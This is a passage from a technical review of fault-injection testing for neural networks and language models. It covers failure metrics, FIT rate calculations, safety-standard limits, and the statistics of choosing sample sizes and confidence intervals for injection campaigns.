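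Averages over all objects can hide how the damage is distributed. Suppose a test has 100 images with ten objects each. A fault that hides nine objects in one image and a fault that hides one object in each of nine images both lower the share of detected objects by 0.9 percentage points, but the first would make a car miss almost everything in one image. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) argues that the usual measure can overestimate or underestimate such hazards. It proposes counting the images in which a fault adds false objects or hides real ones, and also measuring how severe the damage is. In its experiments, a single bit flip could add more than 100 false objects to an image or remove about 90% of the correct detections.

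For language models, the definition of failure can reverse a conclusion about which model is more robust. Chai and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. In each family, the larger model had a smaller share of runs that crashed or changed any token. But when they measured how often each model still completed a task correctly, the larger model was less robust in 11 of 18 comparisons across six tasks, including all three on GSM8K's math problems. Each task used only one question or passage, so these results are weak evidence about any particular model, but they are a good reason not to conclude from token changes alone that larger models are safer.

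Differences in scoring also make tasks hard to compare. As the number of faults rose to eight, GPT-2's share of correct runs on WikiText-2, a language-modelling test, fell from 68.6% to below 10%. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, some models still succeeded in about 60% of runs with eight faults. Chai and colleagues conclude that language modelling is more vulnerable than reasoning, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. They scored WikiText-2 by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each word and shifts with small changes in its probabilities, whereas a GSM8K answer only has to end in the right number.

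The script that extracts an answer from the model's text also affects the score. In the LLMFI study, Huang and colleagues injected faults after the model had given its answer to a multiple-choice question. Phi's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, still moved from 82.82 to 82.71, which they attribute to noise in the extraction, so differences of a tenth of a point on such a test mean very little. They also saw DeepSeek's model switch from English to Chinese after some faults. A script that looks only for the answer letter could mark such an output as correct, even if the user could not read it.

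### Choosing the inputs

The effect of a fault depends on the input, so the inputs should resemble those the system will receive in use. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) calls for a fair sample of what the system will encounter in operation. Using a network's whole test set is often too slow. Ruospo and colleagues injected 37,684 faults into LeNet, and each image took about 47 milliseconds. Running every fault on every image, one after another, would take about 18 hours for their 37 images and 205 days for all 10,000 images in the standard test set.

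One study used only seven images for YOLO, so each image noticeably affected the average. An image of several horses produced more unsafe faults than the others in every layer, with an increase of 10% for faults in the first layer. In one case, the faulty network reported a single sheep. Some studies instead draw a new random image for each fault, which covers more inputs in the same number of runs but does not show how the same fault affects different inputs.

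On the tasks they scored by accuracy, Chai and colleagues used only questions that the model consistently answered correctly without faults. The results are easy to interpret because any change to the answer is for the worse. However, this choice also excludes many inputs for which the model's top scores are close. A tiny error can swap a classifier's top two classes if their scores are 0.40 and 0.38, while swapping scores of 0.95 and 0.02 would take a much larger one. A campaign restricted to correctly answered inputs will therefore probably report fewer failures than the same faults would cause in ordinary use.

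Testing only questions that a model answers correctly is a more serious restriction when the model rarely succeeds. GPT-2 solves only 1.14% of GSM8K problems, and its test question came from that small share. The outcome therefore provides almost no evidence of how faults affect GPT-2's mathematics in general.

Testing a weak model on the whole test set creates a different problem, which the LLMFI study met on its multilingual tests. Suppose a fault replaces 10% of a model's answers to four-option questions with random guesses. A model that normally scores 85% falls to

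0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 25% = 79%

A model that normally scores 30% falls only to 29.5%. The faults affected both models in the same way, but the weaker one had fewer correct answers to lose. Comparing each answer with the answer from the golden run avoids this problem. About 7.5% of answers would change in either model, because three out of four random guesses differ from the original answer.

This comparison requires a repeatable golden run, so Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score. An error that changes the scores but leaves the same token on top has no immediate effect under greedy decoding, but it could change which token is picked in a system that selects tokens randomly. Results from greedy decoding may therefore understate how often faults change the text in such a system.

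### Which faults belong in the denominator

The failure fraction depends on whether inactive faults are counted, as in the earlier example of the two-branch program. Most studies count every injected fault, but Li and colleagues count only those that reached program state visible to software.

Different denominators can make compatible results look contradictory. In Chai and colleagues' study, the larger Llama model had fewer abnormal outcomes overall, yet its components appeared more vulnerable. The overall figure is a share of all injected faults, while the component figure is a share of only the runs in which that component's output was already wrong, which excludes faults masked earlier. A model can therefore mask more faults at the start and still have a higher rate of abnormal outcomes among those that remain.

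Schirmeier and colleagues use a tiny program to show how easily a percentage can mislead. The program stores the word "Hi" and prints it. It runs for eight clock cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, which gives 128 possible single-bit faults. Of these, 48 cause a failure, so 62.5% are harmless. They then add four do-nothing instructions at the start, which raises the number of possible faults to 192. The same 48 cause a failure, so the harmless share rises to 75% even though the program is no safer.

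Leaving out inactive faults does not solve this. If the four added instructions read the memory and discard the result, the program reads the corrupted values, so the extra faults count as active and the harmless share is again 75%. Schirmeier and colleagues instead recommend comparing the estimated number of failures, which is the failure fraction multiplied by the number of possible faults, as in the Cortex-M0 experiments described earlier.

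Their real example involves two small operating-system test programs, before and after the addition of checksums and duplicate copies of important data.

| Program | Harmless faults | Clock cycles | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIN_SEM2 | 87.97% → 99.99% | 559.87 million → 559.91 million | 5.08 × 10¹¹ → 3.15 × 10⁸ |
| SYNC2 | 87.07% → 98.76% | 0.31 million → 10.17 million | 8.55 × 10⁷ → 5.02 × 10⁸ |

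The protection cuts failures by a factor of about 1,600 in BIN_SEM2 but makes them almost six times as common in SYNC2. The protected SYNC2 runs 32 times as long and uses nearly twice as much memory, so it has about 61 times as many possible faults, while the fraction that cause failures drops only tenfold. Judged by percentages alone, the protection would appear to work well for both programs.

A related mistake is to treat all stored values as equally exposed. To save time, experimenters often test one fault per interval between writing a value and reading it, because a flip at any moment in that interval has the same effect. They then have to weight each result by the interval's length. Without the weights, the unprotected SYNC2 appears to mask 53.83% of faults instead of 87.07%.

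*Thales* makes the same point about neural networks. It defines a network's accuracy under faults as

accuracy given a fault = sum over possible faults of (probability of that fault × accuracy with it)

Tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI are normally used to pick weights and activations with equal probability. But a value that stays in the hardware for longer is more likely to be hit by a fault. In two small digit classifiers on Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator, values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to be hit than values in earlier layers. Suppose one value occupies a register for 100 cycles and a fault in it lowers accuracy to 60%, while another occupies a register for one cycle and a fault in it lowers accuracy to 90%. Counting both equally gives an average accuracy of 75%, but weighting them by their time in the register gives 60.3%. *Thales* reports that the usual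 method greatly underestimates the loss of accuracy, partly because it also ignores faults in control circuits.

### From a failure fraction to failures per hour

Engineers usually state failure rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues calculate it with the formula

FIT = sum over components of (raw fault rate × size × failure fraction)

The raw fault rate is the number of faults per billion hours in each megabit of memory, before any masking. The following example assumes 20 raw FIT per megabit and two networks that each use a single memory without error correction:

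| Network | Memory | Failure fraction | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 megabits | 1% | 20 × 80 × 0.01 = 16 |
| B | 20 megabits | 2% | 20 × 20 × 0.02 = 8 |

Network B fails half as often, even though its failure fraction is twice as high, because it has far fewer bits that a fault can hit. At 30 images per second, 8 FIT is one failure in about 13.5 trillion images. Each failure could produce several wrong images, since a corrupted weight persists from one image to the next.

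The formula can also be used to compare how much each component contributes to the failure rate. Li and colleagues applied it to a version of Eyeriss, an accelerator with public design parameters, scaled up to a newer manufacturing process. When the accelerator ran AlexNet with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, the arithmetic circuits contributed only 0.002 FIT, while the buffers that hold data for reuse contributed about 3.2 FIT. A campaign that injected faults only into the arithmetic circuits would therefore have missed nearly all the failures. The buffers contributed more because they are much larger and the accelerator can read a wrong value from them many times.

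For ConvNet, the largest buffer holds 6.125 megabits and has a failure fraction of 69.70%. Multiplying these by the raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit gives the published 87.47 FIT. The figures for the smaller buffers are harder to reproduce. The paper lists 1,344 processing elements, each with a filter memory of 3.52 kilobytes, but the published 62.74 FIT matches a calculation with only 168 elements, the number in the original chip. All 1,344 would give about 500 FIT.

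The failure fraction also has to cover the same hardware as the component size it is multiplied by. Li and colleagues count only active faults but multiply by the size of the whole component, which overstates the FIT rate if part of the component is idle. Hari and colleagues avoid this in SASSIFI by scaling their results by the share of registers in use.

The raw rate is the least certain part of the calculation. Li and colleagues corrected a mistake in a published measurement on an older process, then extrapolated their rate from it. *Thales* assumes 600 FIT per megabyte, or 75 per megabit, which would raise network A to 60 FIT and network B to 30. Schirmeier and colleagues cite three large studies of main memory that found only 0.044 to 0.066 FIT per megabit. The ratio between A and B stays the same as long as both use the same kind of memory, so the comparison is much more reliable than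 either figure. Radiation tests can measure a device's failure rate directly.

### What safety standards require

Functional-safety standards limit how often hardware may fail dangerously, so a failure fraction alone cannot show that a system meets them. According to a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, the ISO 26262 standard for road vehicles requires the whole chip to have a soft-error rate below 10 FIT at ASIL-D, its strictest level. In 2017, the same team wrote in some places that the standard "suggests" this limit and in another that it "requires" it, so anyone preparing a safety case should check the standard itself.

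Ten FIT is one failure per 100 million hours. At that rate, a million cars each driven for 300 hours a year would have about three failures a year. The accelerator is only part of the chip, so its failures can make up only part of the 10 FIT limit. Network B's 8 FIT would leave 2 for the rest of the chip, and network A would exceed the limit by itself. With the higher raw rate from *Thales*, both networks would exceed it.

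In the published Eyeriss figures, the buffers alone contribute about 157 FIT with ConvNet and 3.2 with AlexNet, so the same hardware could exceed the limit with one network and stay below it with another. These figures count every change in the top class as a failure. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that could fail to brake because it mistakes a truck for a bird. Mistaking the truck for a bus might make no difference, so the SDC rate can be higher than the rate of dangerous failures. It can also be too low for a safety case if it leaves out system crashes, since a car that loses its vision system may be in danger too.

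### What another group needs to repeat a campaign

Li and colleagues' 2025 article collects published estimates of how often a fault changes a vision network's output. The estimates range from 0.092% to 1.62%, except for one listed only as "very low". VGG16's figure is about seven times VGG19's, but the VGG16 study used 32-bit fixed-point numbers and the VGG19 study used 8-bit integers. A reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the network or the number format.

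Huang and colleagues set a good example by reporting the exact model and dataset identifiers, the number of worked examples in each prompt, the GPU, the software versions and the number of repeats. They still could not quite match the official fault-free scores on several tasks, because Microsoft had not published its prompt templates. The table lists what a report needs to include and why.

| What to state | Why it matters |
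|---|---|
| Exact weights and number format | Ruospo and colleagues warn that even a small update to the weights could change the result. |
| Inputs, how the researchers chose them, and the fault-free score | One unusual image can shift a small average, and a weak model can hide the effect of faults. |
| For language models, the prompts, decoding rule and maximum answer length | All three affect the golden run. |
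| Type of fault, injection level, eligible bits, timing and duration | A campaign limited to exponent bits gives a much higher failure fraction than one that covers all bits. |
| Number of possible faults, number injected, and the chance of drawing each | Readers need these to estimate total failures and correct for unequal exposure. |
| Exact failure rule, including thresholds, extraction scripts and the treatment of crashes | "SDC-1" already has two meanings in the literature. |
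| Raw counts of every outcome, including masked faults | Readers can then calculate the result with a different denominator. |
| Processor and software versions | The same layer can run as different instructions on two GPUs. |
| For FIT rates, the raw rate and its source, component sizes, the share in use and any error correction | Readers can then check the calculation or repeat it for another device. |

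## How many faults to inject

A small image classifier can have millions of possible faults, and injecting all of them may take weeks. Experimenters therefore inject a random sample and use it to estimate the fraction of faults that cause a failure. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, criticized published studies for never quantifying the confidence in such estimates. They derived a formula for the number of faults needed to estimate this fraction with a chosen accuracy, and many studies of neural networks now use it.

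### Deriving the formula

The formula has five symbols:

- **N** is the size of the fault population.
- **n** is the number of faults to inject.
- **p** is the true failure fraction, which the campaign is trying to estimate.
- **e** is the margin of error, written as a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01.
- **t** is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the confidence level: 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%.

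It follows in four steps.

1. Two campaigns that draw different random faults will get slightly different failure fractions. The standard deviation of these results is √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the sample halves the spread.
2. A campaign does not inject the same fault twice, so the uncertainty shrinks further as the sample approaches the full list. Multiplying by √((N − n)/(N − 1)) accounts for this. The factor is 1 for a single fault and 0 when the campaign covers the whole list.
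3. In large samples, the results roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the margin of error is t standard deviations:

 e = t × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

4. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

 n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

The experimenter has to choose a value for p, the failure fraction, before the campaign has measured it. Choosing 0.5 gives the largest sample, because p(1 − p) peaks there at 0.25, compared with 0.0099 at p = 0.01. The margin of error will then be no wider than planned, whatever the true failure fraction is.

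In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues list t as 3.09 for a confidence level of 99.9%, but that value corresponds to 99.8%, and the correct value is 3.29.

### The calculation for ResNet-20

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, applied the formula to ResNet-20, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The network has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1:

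N = 268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144

For a margin of one point at 99% confidence, e²(N − 1) is 1,717.4 and t²p(1 − p) is 1.6641. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1,032, so

n = 17,174,144 / 1,033 ≈ 16,625

Smaller margins quickly become expensive:

| Margin of error | Faults to inject | Share of the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 666 | 0.004% |
| 1 point | 16,625 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 points | 1,517,100 | 9% |
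| 0.01 points | 15,567,517 | 91% |

With a margin of error of one percentage point, the size of the network hardly affects how many injections are needed. MobileNetV2 has 141,029,376 possible stuck-at faults, about eight times as many as ResNet-20, but needs only 14 more injections. Even an infinite number of possible faults would require only 16,641 injections. This helps with soft errors, because Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues point out that N, the number of possible faults, must then also account for every moment at which a fault could strike.

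Half of the stuck-at faults in such a list have no effect, so a failure fraction of 1% over the full list means that 2% of the faults that change a weight cause a failure.

### Ranking layers from a network-wide sample

The most common misuse of the formula is to rank layers or bit positions using one sample drawn from the whole network. The one-point margin applies only to the network as a whole. Each layer receives faults in proportion to its size, so the first layer of ResNet-20, which has only 432 weights, receives 27 of the 16,625 faults.

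| Part of ResNet-20 | Faults in the sample | Worst-case margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1 point |
| Each of the five largest layers | 2,284 | 2.7 points |
| Each bit position, across all layers | about 520 | 5.7 points |
| Last layer | 40 | 20 points |
| First layer | 27 | 25 points |

With 27 faults, the first layer's measured failure fraction can only be 0%, 3.7%, 7.4% and so on. If the true figure is 2%, there is a 58% chance that none of the 27 faults causes a failure and the layer looks safe. Otherwise, it looks at least 1.8 times as vulnerable as it is. There are also too few faults to rank the bit positions within this layer, because each position gets less than one fault on average.

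### The four Bernoulli assumptions

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues trace the misuse to the assumptions behind the formula. The formula treats each injection as a Bernoulli trial, a yes-or-no experiment like a coin toss. A series of such trials has to meet four conditions:

1. Each trial has only two possible outcomes, here failure or no failure.
2. The outcome of one trial does not affect the others.
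3. The experimenter fixes the number of trials.
4. The probability of failure is the same in every trial.

A seat-belt check illustrates the fourth condition. If officers treat all vehicles alike, every driver has the same probability of not wearing a belt. If they sort drivers by age, those under 20 may have a different probability from those in their fifties, and the drivers no longer form a single series of Bernoulli trials.

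Some layers and bit positions are much more vulnerable than others. The researchers conclude that a network-wide sample can give the overall failure fraction but cannot identify the most critical layer or bit. To do that, the experimenter has to divide the fault list into groups in which equal probability is a reasonable assumption, such as all faults in one bit position of one layer, and apply the formula to each group. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) had already studied confidence limits for this kind of sampling in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*.

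The advice is sound, but the problem is mainly sample size. As long as the experimenter draws faults at random from the full list, every draw has the same chance of picking a harmful one, however much the faults differ. That chance is the overall failure fraction, so the network-wide estimate is valid. The 27 faults that fell in the first layer are also a random sample of that layer's faults, but they are too few to estimate its failure fraction precisely.

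Faults within a group can also differ in how dangerous they are, even when the list is divided by layer and bit. The *TreeFI* experiments described earlier showed that flipping the same bit in the same layer can be harmless for some values and very damaging for others. Drawing faults at random within each group accounts for these differences too.

Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues later made the objection more simply, criticizing studies that used results for a whole network to draw conclusions about its bits, "ignoring the change in the margin of error".

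A network-wide sample cannot reliably rank layers when the differences between them are small compared with each layer's margin of error, but it can reveal very large differences. In ResNet-20, for example, none of the faults in bits 0 to 19 changes a prediction, while faults in bit 30 cause most of the failures. About 520 faults per bit position are plenty to show that contrast.

### Checking the samples against every possible fault

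To test their sampling schemes, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues injected every stuck-at fault in both networks and ran all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each fault. This took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2 on a computer with a desktop GPU. They report in the later paper that 1.16% of faults were critical in ResNet-20 and 1.11% in MobileNetV2.

The later paper describes the failure fraction of bit 30 as close to 50%. But in ResNet-20 it can be at most about 37%, because bit 30 accounts for one fault in 32 and the overall failure fraction is 1.16%.

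The researchers compared four sampling methods, each designed for a one-point margin of error at 99% confidence. One estimates p from the network's weights, and the other three use p = 0.5. For those three, the table gives the average margin of error for a single layer of ResNet-20, calculated after the campaign.

| Sampling scheme | Separate fault lists | Faults injected | Average margin per layer |
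|---|---|---|---|
| Network-wise | 1 | 16,625 | 1.57 points |
| Layer-wise | 20 | 307,650 | 0.19 points |
| Bit-wise within each layer | 640 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points |

At the average speed of the exhaustive campaign, these samples would take about 50 minutes, 16 hours and 11 days.

The last two margins are far below the planned one point because the researchers planned for p = 0.5, but the true failure fraction was close to 1%. The later paper calculates the margin after a campaign by replacing p with the observed failure fraction, p̂:

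measured margin = t × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

For a layer with 16,524 injected faults and a failure fraction of 1.16%, this gives about 0.2 points, in line with the table.

The researchers do not consider this approach statistically valid because the network-wise average exceeds one point. Their objection is fair for conclusions about layers. For the network as a whole, 16,625 faults would be enough to estimate the 1.16% to within about 0.2 points, which is better than planned.

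The results for MobileNetV2 are harder to interpret than those for ResNet-20, which are the safer guide. Network-wise sampling gave an average margin of 3.28 points per layer, which is plausible because the network has 54 layers and some received only a few faults. The reported margins are 0.01 points for layer-wise sampling and 0.001 points for bit-wise sampling, but the formula gives roughly 0.2 and 0.05 points for a typical layer, using the published sample sizes and a failure fraction of 1.11%.

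The network-wise sample is enough to estimate the overall failure fraction. Ranking the layers takes 307,650 faults. Ranking the 32 bit positions across the whole network takes 516,496, because each position needs its own sample of about 16,000. Only ranking the bit positions within each layer requires the full 4.9 million. Other methods reduce these numbers by estimating p from the weights, updating it during the campaign, or grouping faults by the value they corrupt.

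Two mistakes are easy to make with separate samples. The first is to pool them without weights. The first layer of ResNet-20 holds 0.16% of all possible faults but 3.4% of the layer-wise sample, so a simple average would give it about 21 times its proper weight. The correct calculation is

overall failure fraction = sum over layers of (faults possible in the layer / N) × (failure fraction of the layer)

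Another mistake is to forget how many confidence intervals the study contains. At 99% confidence, about one interval in 100 misses the true value. Among 640 combinations of layer and bit, about six intervals will miss by chance, and a bit that looks unusually vulnerable may be one of these cases. Repeating the injections for that bit with a new random sample tests this with little extra computation.

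### Small failure fractions need a relative margin

A margin of one percentage point is narrow for a failure fraction of 30% but wide for one of 1.16%. In the second case, the true value could be anything from 0.16% to 2.16%, a range of more than 13 to 1. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a five-point margin around an estimate of 0.16% puts the true value between 0% and 5.16%. They note that many studies use a five-point margin, but they advise against it for safety-critical systems.

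The margin of error in the failure fraction also makes the number of failures per hour uncertain. Network A in the earlier FIT example had a failure fraction of 1%, or 16 failures per billion hours. With a margin of error of one percentage point, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 32, which is too wide a range to tell whether the network meets a limit of 10.

The cautious choice of p = 0.5 often hides this problem because it makes the sample much larger than a one-point margin requires. An experimenter who expects a failure fraction of 1.16% and puts that value into the formula needs only about 760 faults, but the actual margin is then about one point, which makes the result almost useless for a failure fraction that small.

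For rare failures, it is better to set the margin relative to the failure fraction itself. Dividing the margin by p and ignoring the small correction for the size of the list gives

relative margin ≈ t / √(number of failures observed)

The relative accuracy of the estimated failure fraction depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. At 95% confidence, 10 failures give a relative margin of error of about 62%, 100 failures give 20%, and 400 failures give 10%. To observe 400 failures, a campaign needs about 40,000 injections if the failure fraction is 1%, and about 400,000 if it is 0.1%.

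*Whose Fault Is It*, a paper on fault analysis for ISO 26262, gives similar advice for chips. It recommends choosing an initial sample size inversely proportional to the share of faults expected to become failures. The sample should then be enlarged if the results differ considerably from expectations or are too uncertain to compare with the safety target.

### Why the usual interval fails for rare failures

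The standard, or Wald, interval is the observed failure fraction plus or minus t standard deviations. It relies on the same normal approximation as the sample-size formula. The approximation is poor when a campaign produces few failures, because the possible results are then a few separate values instead of a smooth curve.

In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the standard (Wald) confidence interval contains the true value. When the true fraction is 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% with 592.

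The sudden drop comes from campaigns that observe exactly one failure, where the upper end of the interval is about 2.958/n. With 591 trials this is 0.5006%, so the interval includes 0.5%, but with 592 it is 0.4997%, and the interval no longer does. About 15% of campaigns of this size observe one failure. Campaigns that observe two failures cause a similar drop between 953 and 954 trials, where the share of intervals that include 0.5% falls from 94.8% to 85.2%.

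Textbook rules for when to use the interval are unreliable. One common rule allows it if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, but Brown and colleagues showed that the share of intervals containing the true fraction can then fall to 87.5% or lower, even in very large samples. They also found that, for samples of up to 45 trials, a nominal 99% interval contains the true fraction less than 99% of the time, whatever that fraction is. The network-wise samples for the first and last layers of ResNet-20, with 27 and 40 faults, are both within this range.

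If there are no failures, the observed fraction and the width of the interval are both zero, which suggests complete certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports such intervals in tests of language models, along with others that extend below 0% or above 100%. In a fault-injection campaign, a layer without failures likewise gets a measured margin of zero, which makes the average margin over all layers look smaller than it is. A campaign that stops as soon as its measured margin is small enough could also stop far too early.

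### Intervals that work better

Statisticians have several replacements. The Wilson interval shifts the centre away from zero and widens the interval when failures are few. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends it for small samples and extreme results. Its centre and half-width are

centre = (p̂ + t²/2n) / (1 + t²/n)

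half-width = t / (1 + t²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + t²/4n²)

The Agresti–Coull interval is easier to calculate by hand. At 95% confidence, the experimenter adds two imaginary failures and two imaginary harmless faults to the results, then uses the standard formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a neutral assumption about the failure fraction.

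The table compares three 95% intervals for a campaign of 1,000 faults, in percent.

| Failures observed | Standard interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.37 |
| 1 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.56 | 0.003 to 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 0.54 to 1.83 | 0.48 to 1.83 |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones, mainly because it is simple. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true value at least 95% of the time in almost every case, and the extra width was modest.

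That extra width is probably worth accepting in a safety argument. Brown and colleagues warn that the ordinary Wilson and Jeffreys intervals miss the true value too often when it is extremely close to 0 or 1, as it should be for a well-protected system.

### When no fault causes a failure

Zero failures in n trials do not show that the failure fraction is zero, but they do limit how large it can be. If the true fraction is p, the chance of observing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

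(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Injecting 1,000 faults without a failure therefore supports the claim that the failure fraction is below about 0.3%. The upper ends of the intervals in the table are slightly higher because a two-sided interval splits the 5% chance of error between both sides, while this bound puts it all on one.

If 27 faults injected into the first layer of ResNet-20 all proved harmless, the layer's failure fraction could still be more than 10%. For bit 0, a sample of about 16,000 faults without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.019% on the failure fraction. Bit 0 has 536,692 possible faults, so as many as 100 of them could still be critical. The exhaustive campaign showed that none are, which a sample of that size could not have done.

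The bound can also help plan a campaign. Network A has 80 megabits of memory and a raw rate of 20 FIT per megabit, or 1,600 faults per billion hours. To stay below 10 failures per billion hours, its failure fraction must be below 0.625%. A campaign of 480 faults without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence. If one fault causes a failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the campaign needs about 760 faults for the same claim. The experimenter should choose the number of faults in advance, because adding faults until the bound looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

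### Counting independent trials

The formulas require independent trials, and a campaign often has fewer independent trials than runs. If an experimenter injects 100 weight faults and runs each on 10,000 images, the campaign produces a million predictions but tests only 100 faults. If each fault is either harmful on every image or harmless on every image, a margin of error based on a million trials will be 100 times too small.

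Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting each fault as one trial, however many images they run. However, the result for each fault is then a number of wrong predictions between 0 and 10,000, while a Bernoulli trial has only two possible outcomes. They call a fault critical if it changes the top prediction, but do not specify for how many images it must do so.

The same problem arises in studies of language models that repeat questions. In the LLMFI experiments, Huang and colleagues ran ten trials per question in each setting, with a new random fault each time, and their main table gives accuracies without intervals. The model tends to get a hard question wrong in all ten trials, regardless of the faults.

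One remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for correlation between results in the same group. If all ten answers to each question were always the same, this correction would make the margin of error √10, or about 3.2, times as wide. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave unreliable intervals in simulations with up to 100 questions. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the differences between groups.

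Dependence can also be useful. When researchers compare a protected and an unprotected network, injecting the same faults into both reduces the uncertainty. Suppose 10,000 faults cause 200 failures without protection and 150 with it, and 140 of these faults cause a failure in both versions. The difference is 0.5 points either way, but the 95% margin depends on the design:

| Design | Calculation of the standard error | 95% margin |
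|---|---|---|
| Different random faults in each version | √((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 10,000) | 0.36 points |
| The same faults in both versions | √((0.007 − 0.005²) / 10,000) | 0.16 points |

In the second calculation, 0.007 is the share of faults that cause only one version of the network to fail. Of these faults, 60 cause only the unprotected version to fail and 10 only the protected one. The researchers would need about five times as many injections to get the same margin if they injected different faults into each version.

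### Errors that more injections cannot reduce

The margin of error covers only sampling error, which is the difference between the sample's result and the result for the complete fault list. It doesn't measure how well the list represents faults in real hardware. *TreeFI* draws this distinction explicitly. Its experiments include 9,437,184 activation faults in ResNet8, enough to check the sampled estimates against the full population. Its stated goal, however, is to reduce the number of injections for a given fault population, not to judge whether the fault model is realistic.

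The exhaustive ResNet-20 campaign injected every fault on its list, so its 1.16% figure has no sampling error with respect to that list. The figure covers permanent faults in 32-bit weights, with every fault counted equally and no error correction, but not faults in activations, addresses or control circuits. Another network trained in the same way might also give a different figure, as Pyne and colleagues found in their fault-tolerance experiments.

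This kind of error can be much larger than the margin. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the crash shares for the file compressor's arithmetic instructions differed by 40 percentage points between compiler-level and machine-level injection. With 1,000 faults at each level, the 95% margins are only about three points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Injecting a million faults at the compiler level would reduce that level's margin to about 0.1 points but leave the gap unchanged.

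A small campaign at a more detailed level can be a better use of the same computing time. Even in the worst case, 666 faults give a margin of error of five percentage points at 99% confidence, more than enough to reveal a gap of that size.

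## Sampling methods that need fewer injections

Ranking the bit positions within each layer of ResNet-20 takes 4.9 million injections if the experimenter assumes the worst case, in which half of faults cause a failure (p = 0.5). Most of these injections are unnecessary, because in most bit positions almost no fault causes a failure. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, a large group in which 1% of faults cause a failure needs about 660 injections, compared with 16,600 when p is assumed to be 0.5.

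It is hard to know p before the campaign, so researchers have tried to guess it from the stored numbers, earlier injections, or both. A wrong guess doesn't bias the estimate as long as the experimenter draws faults at random within each group, because the guess only sets the sample size. But a guess that is too low makes the sample too small, so the actual margin of error is wider than planned.

### Guessing p from the weights

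Data-aware sampling, which Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues introduced, rests on the idea that a flip is more likely to cause a failure if it changes the weight a lot. The experimenter sets p for each of the 32 bit positions as follows:

1. Count the share of weights in which the bit is 0 and the share in which it is 1.
2. Calculate how much a weight changes on average when the bit flips from 0 to 1, and when it flips from 1 to 0.
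3. Combine the two into one average change, D = (share of zeros × change from 0 to 1) + (share of ones × change from 1 to 0).
4. Rescale D so that the bit with the smallest average change gets p = 0 and the bit with the largest gets p = 0.5:

 p = 0.5 × (D − smallest D) / (largest D − smallest D)

The sample-size formula then gives the number of faults to inject for each combination of layer and bit. For ResNet-20 the total falls from 4,885,760 to 207,837, and for MobileNetV2 from 14,894,400 to 778,951.

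Most of the remaining injections target one bit position. Each of the five largest layers of ResNet-20 receives 16,563 faults, and a bit position with p = 0.5 needs 13,577 of them. A single position, presumably bit 30, therefore takes 82% of the layer's sample, and the other 31 share the rest. The experimenter has to correct for this by weighting the results by bit position before calculating the layer's failure fraction. If a third of the faults in bit 30 cause a failure and no others do, 27% of the injected faults will cause failures, but the layer's true failure fraction is only about 1%.

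The researchers checked the method against their exhaustive campaigns, layer by layer. The average margin for a layer of ResNet-20 was 0.08 points, compared with 0.06 for the full 4.9 million faults. This is good evidence for the layer totals but weaker for individual bits, where a bad guess would do the most harm. A bit with p = 0.001 gets only about 66 faults, and if its true failure fraction were 5%, the margin would be about 7 points instead of one. The method also gives a bit position the same p in every layer, so it cannot account for some layers being more sensitive.

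### Updating p during the campaign

Iterative sampling needs no prior analysis of the weights. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues start with p = 0.5 and a wide error margin in the sample-size formula, which gives a small sample. They inject those faults and calculate the failure fraction P and the margin E from the results. If E is still above the target, they put P into the formula, inject the additional faults needed, and recalculate P and E from all the faults injected so far.

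They also choose how far to narrow the margin in each round. If a third of E is still above the goal, the next planned margin is

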